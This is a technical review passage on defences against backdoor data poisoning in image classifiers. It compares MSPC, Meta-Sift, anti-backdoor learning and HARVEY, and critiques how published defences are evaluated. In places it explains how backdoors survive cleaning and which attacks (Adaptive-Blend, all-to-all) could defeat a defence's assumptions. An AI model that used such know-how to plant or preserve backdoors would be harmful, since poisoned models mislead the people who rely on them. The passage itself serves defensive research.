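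### A high AUROC and a working backdoor

On the ImageNet subset, Blend survived in every run, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. MSPC had caught 93.5% of the poison and flagged just 0.3% of the clean images. Out of every 100,000 images, 10,000 were poisoned and 650 of those remained, alongside 89,730 clean ones:

$$\frac{650}{650+89{,}730}=0.7\%.$$

If the subset's 200 classes are equally large, each makes up 0.5% of the data, so the target class has at most 500 clean images per 100,000. That is fewer than the 650 poisoned images that remain after the cleaning. More than half of the images with the target label are therefore poisoned, and the new model learns the backdoor again.

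AUROC would have misled a defender here. It was 0.984 for this attack, which kept a success rate of 89%, and 0.951 for BadNets on CIFAR-10, whose success rate fell to 0.5%. AUROC counts ranking errors regardless of their consequences. A false alarm reduces accuracy somewhat, but a missed poisoned image can help plant the backdoor again.

Suppose a detector scores 93.5% of the poisoned images above every clean image and ranks the rest at random among the clean ones. Its AUROC is $0.935+0.065/2\approx0.97$, but the defender can't remove all the poison without deleting nearly the whole dataset. A detector that flags the entire target class of CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of only about 0.95, but deleting the images it flags removes all the poison.

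The true positive rate is more informative about safety, but it isn't enough either. A detector that misses 6.5% of the poisoned images leaves 650 of them per 100,000 training images when the poisoning rate is 10%, and about 20 when it is 0.3%. The effect on the next model depends on how many poisoned images remain and how many clean images share their label.

Pal and colleagues write that they don't advocate retraining and used it only to show the effect of identifying the poisoned examples. They let the user decide how to respond and mention unlearning as an alternative.

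### Keeping only what is surely clean

A defender may not need to find every poisoned image, because many defences work from a small set of trusted images. Zeng and colleagues developed Meta-Sift to extract such a set from the suspect data. A set smaller than 1% of the dataset is often enough, so the method can discard every doubtful image and most of the clean ones.

Poisoned data differ from clean data, so a model trained only on the clean part of a dataset should make large errors on the poisoned part. Meta-Sift looks for the split that makes this error as large as possible. There are far too many splits to try, so it gives each image a weight that places it between the two sides and adjusts the weights gradually. It repeats this on randomly perturbed copies of the images and combines the results to choose the cleanest images.

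The chosen set has to be almost perfectly clean. Zeng and colleagues showed this by adding poisoned or mislabelled images to the trusted sets of five existing defences.

| Defence | Bad images in the trusted set | Measure | With a clean set | With the bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | 1 of 100 | Share of poison found | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC for spotting backdoored models | 0.999 | 0.628 |
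| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy despite wrong labels | 91.2% | 81.8% |

The paper's abstract says the five deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% bad data, but in these tests only I-BAU had less than 1% bad data, and MW-Net had 20%. Even so, a single bad image made the Frequency Detector useless.

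Picking images at random therefore almost never works at high poisoning rates. With 10% poison, the chance that 100 random images are all clean is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. Existing outlier detectors didn't solve the problem. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, one of them selected no clean images, although about 90% of a random selection would have been clean. Meta-Sift selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks.

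In the BadNets comparison by Pal and colleagues, Meta-Sift did less well when it had to keep most of the clean images, whereas MSPC kept no poisoned ones. But after a Blend attack on the ImageNet subset, 100 images drawn at random from those MSPC kept would all be clean only about half the time. MSPC could supply trusted images for a method like PSC after some attacks but not others, and the defender wouldn't know which kind of attack had occurred.

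### Unlearning a short list

Removing poisoned examples works only if the defender finds nearly all of them, whereas unlearning can start from a small fraction. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) uses the 1% of examples with the lowest error early in training, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10. The defender trains the model further on the rest, then briefly adjusts it to increase its error on those 500. If most of them are poisoned, the model loses the link between the trigger and the target label, even for poisoned images outside the 500.

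Such a list needs high precision. Most of the images that MSPC flags on CIFAR-10 under BadNets are clean, so unlearning all of them would damage the model's ordinary abilities. Taking only the highest-scoring images might not help, because MSPC has only twelve possible scores and thousands of images can tie for the highest.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tested ABL on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. On average across six attacks, it lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 12% and accuracy from 93.8% to 88.6%, but the WaNet attack still succeeded 56% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, ABL stopped five of the attacks, but Blend still succeeded 99.99% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate how well ABL would work in practice, because they tried six values of one of its settings for each attack and reported the one that gave the best defence. A real defender can't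 choose the setting this way because they can't measure attack success.

### Strengthening the backdoor to find it

Zhao and Wressnegger propose a method of their own, HARVEY, which deliberately trains a model to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. Such a model should fit the poisoned images and little besides. The method uses no clean data and works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset for 20 passes and select the half of the images with the lowest error.
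2. Train a new reference model on the selected images, then make it unlearn the others. Score the whole dataset with it, flag the images it fits well, and select the best-fitting half of those for the next round. Repeat this for 20 rounds.
3. Re-examine the flagged images with the reference model from the first round, and return those that it fits badly to the clean set.
4. Train the final model on the clean set.

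The third step deals with the target class. By the last round, the reference model is so biased towards the target label that it also fits most clean images with that label, much as MSPC seems to flag them. The first-round model can still separate these clean images from the poisoned ones.

HARVEY measures error with reverse cross-entropy, which for an image with the label $y$ comes to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}}=C\,\big(1-p(y\mid x)\big),$$

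where $p(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for that label and $C$ is a constant. The threshold is $C/2$, so the method flags an image when the model gives its label a probability above 50%. (The paper sets $C=-\ln 10^{-5}$, half of which is 5.76, but prints a threshold of 4.61.)

This error and ordinary cross-entropy, $-\ln p(y\mid x)$, both fall as the probability rises, so they rank the images in the same order. Zhao and Wressnegger say this error separates the two groups better, but their comparison used a threshold of 5.0 for cross-entropy, which flags any image whose label gets a probability above 0.7%. A threshold this broad removed too many clean images and lowered accuracy to between 84% and 90%. The advantage of reverse cross-entropy is that it has a natural halfway point, so the defender doesn't have to choose a threshold.

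The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18. The poisoning rate is 10%, except for the label-consistent attack, which poisons half of the target class.

| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, HARVEY | Attack success, HARVEY | Poison found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8% | 93.3% | 0.6% | 100% | 56% |
| Trojan | 93.6% | 94.0% | 0.9% | 99.8% | 75% |
| Blend | 94.0% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 100% | 70% |
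| Label-consistent | 94.3% | 93.5% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 61% |
| IAD | 93.6% | 93.1% | 0.8% | 100% | 68% |
| WaNet | 93.4% | 93.6% | 1.2% | 98.5% | 67% |

With a precision of 56% on BadNets, HARVEY removed almost 4,000 clean images, or 8.8% of them, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. MSPC removed 15.6% of the clean images, and accuracy fell by seven points. The two teams trained their models differently, but a gap this large suggests that which clean images a method removes matters more than how many. A few thousand false alarms do little harm when they are spread over all the classes, but if they make up one whole class, the model can no longer recognise it.

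On Tiny ImageNet, HARVEY kept attack success below 0.5% and accuracy at the level of an undefended model. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.56 for ABL and 0.52 for ordinary training, although the paper's text describes it as slightly faster than ABL. The extra half hour hardly matters if the dataset is cleaned only once.

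Zhao and Wressnegger also tested an attacker who fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean picture, hoping the reference model will learn the copies instead of the trigger. The backdoor still failed, with a success rate of at most 2.6%, but accuracy fell to as low as 88.1%.

HARVEY's main tests leave out the attacks most likely to make it fail. Its first selection assumes that poisoned images are easier to learn than clean ones. ABL makes the same assumption, and its ranking of Adaptive-Blend images was slightly worse than chance. If the half that HARVEY selects first contained no more than half of the poisoned images, HARVEY would strengthen the backdoor with some of them and unlearn it with the rest. All-to-all and untargeted attacks could cause the same problem, but all six attacks in the main tests have a single target label. FLARE, which looks for unusual activations, stopped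 all-to-all and untargeted attacks in its own team's retraining experiments.

### Why published results are hard to compare

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed how researchers had evaluated backdoor defences in 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that 73% were tested only on the two small datasets. The choice of dataset matters for pixel scaling because MSPC usually raises far more false alarms on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny ImageNet.

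Only 48% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported accuracy on clean images, and about 5% of all the papers reported running times. Most also didn't discuss what happens when the data contain no poison, a serious omission for dataset cleaning, where the defender doesn't know whether there was an attack. On clean CIFAR-10, plain pixel scaling flags almost a third of the images and MSPC hardly any, but AUROC can't measure this difference because it is undefined without poisoned examples.

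The choice of attacks also favours the defences. BadNets and Blend were the most common, and none of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knew the defence. Poisoning rates varied without a common standard, so readers often can't work out what precision two methods would have on the same dataset.

Results from a single run can also mislead. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times, accuracy stayed stable for most of the defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. They recommend reporting the spread along with the average. For WaNet under MSPC, only the printed standard deviation indicates that one of the three cleanings failed.

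They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, using each defence's default settings. SCALE-UP, the original pixel-scaling test, left an average attack success rate of 49% on CIFAR-100 when the poisoning rate was 0.5%, and 84% when it was 20%. Meta-Sift did well on the full ImageNet, with accuracy between 66% and 80% and attack success of at most 1%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was about 12%, even without poison. Training on a small sifted subset could explain the CIFAR-100 result, but not why Meta-Sift did so well on ImageNet, which is much larger.

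These averages also have weaknesses. They combine several networks and attacks, including clean-label ones, and leave out runs that crashed or timed out. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. Tuning each defence would have risked making it look better than it would be in practice, because a defender who doesn't know the attack has nothing to tune against.
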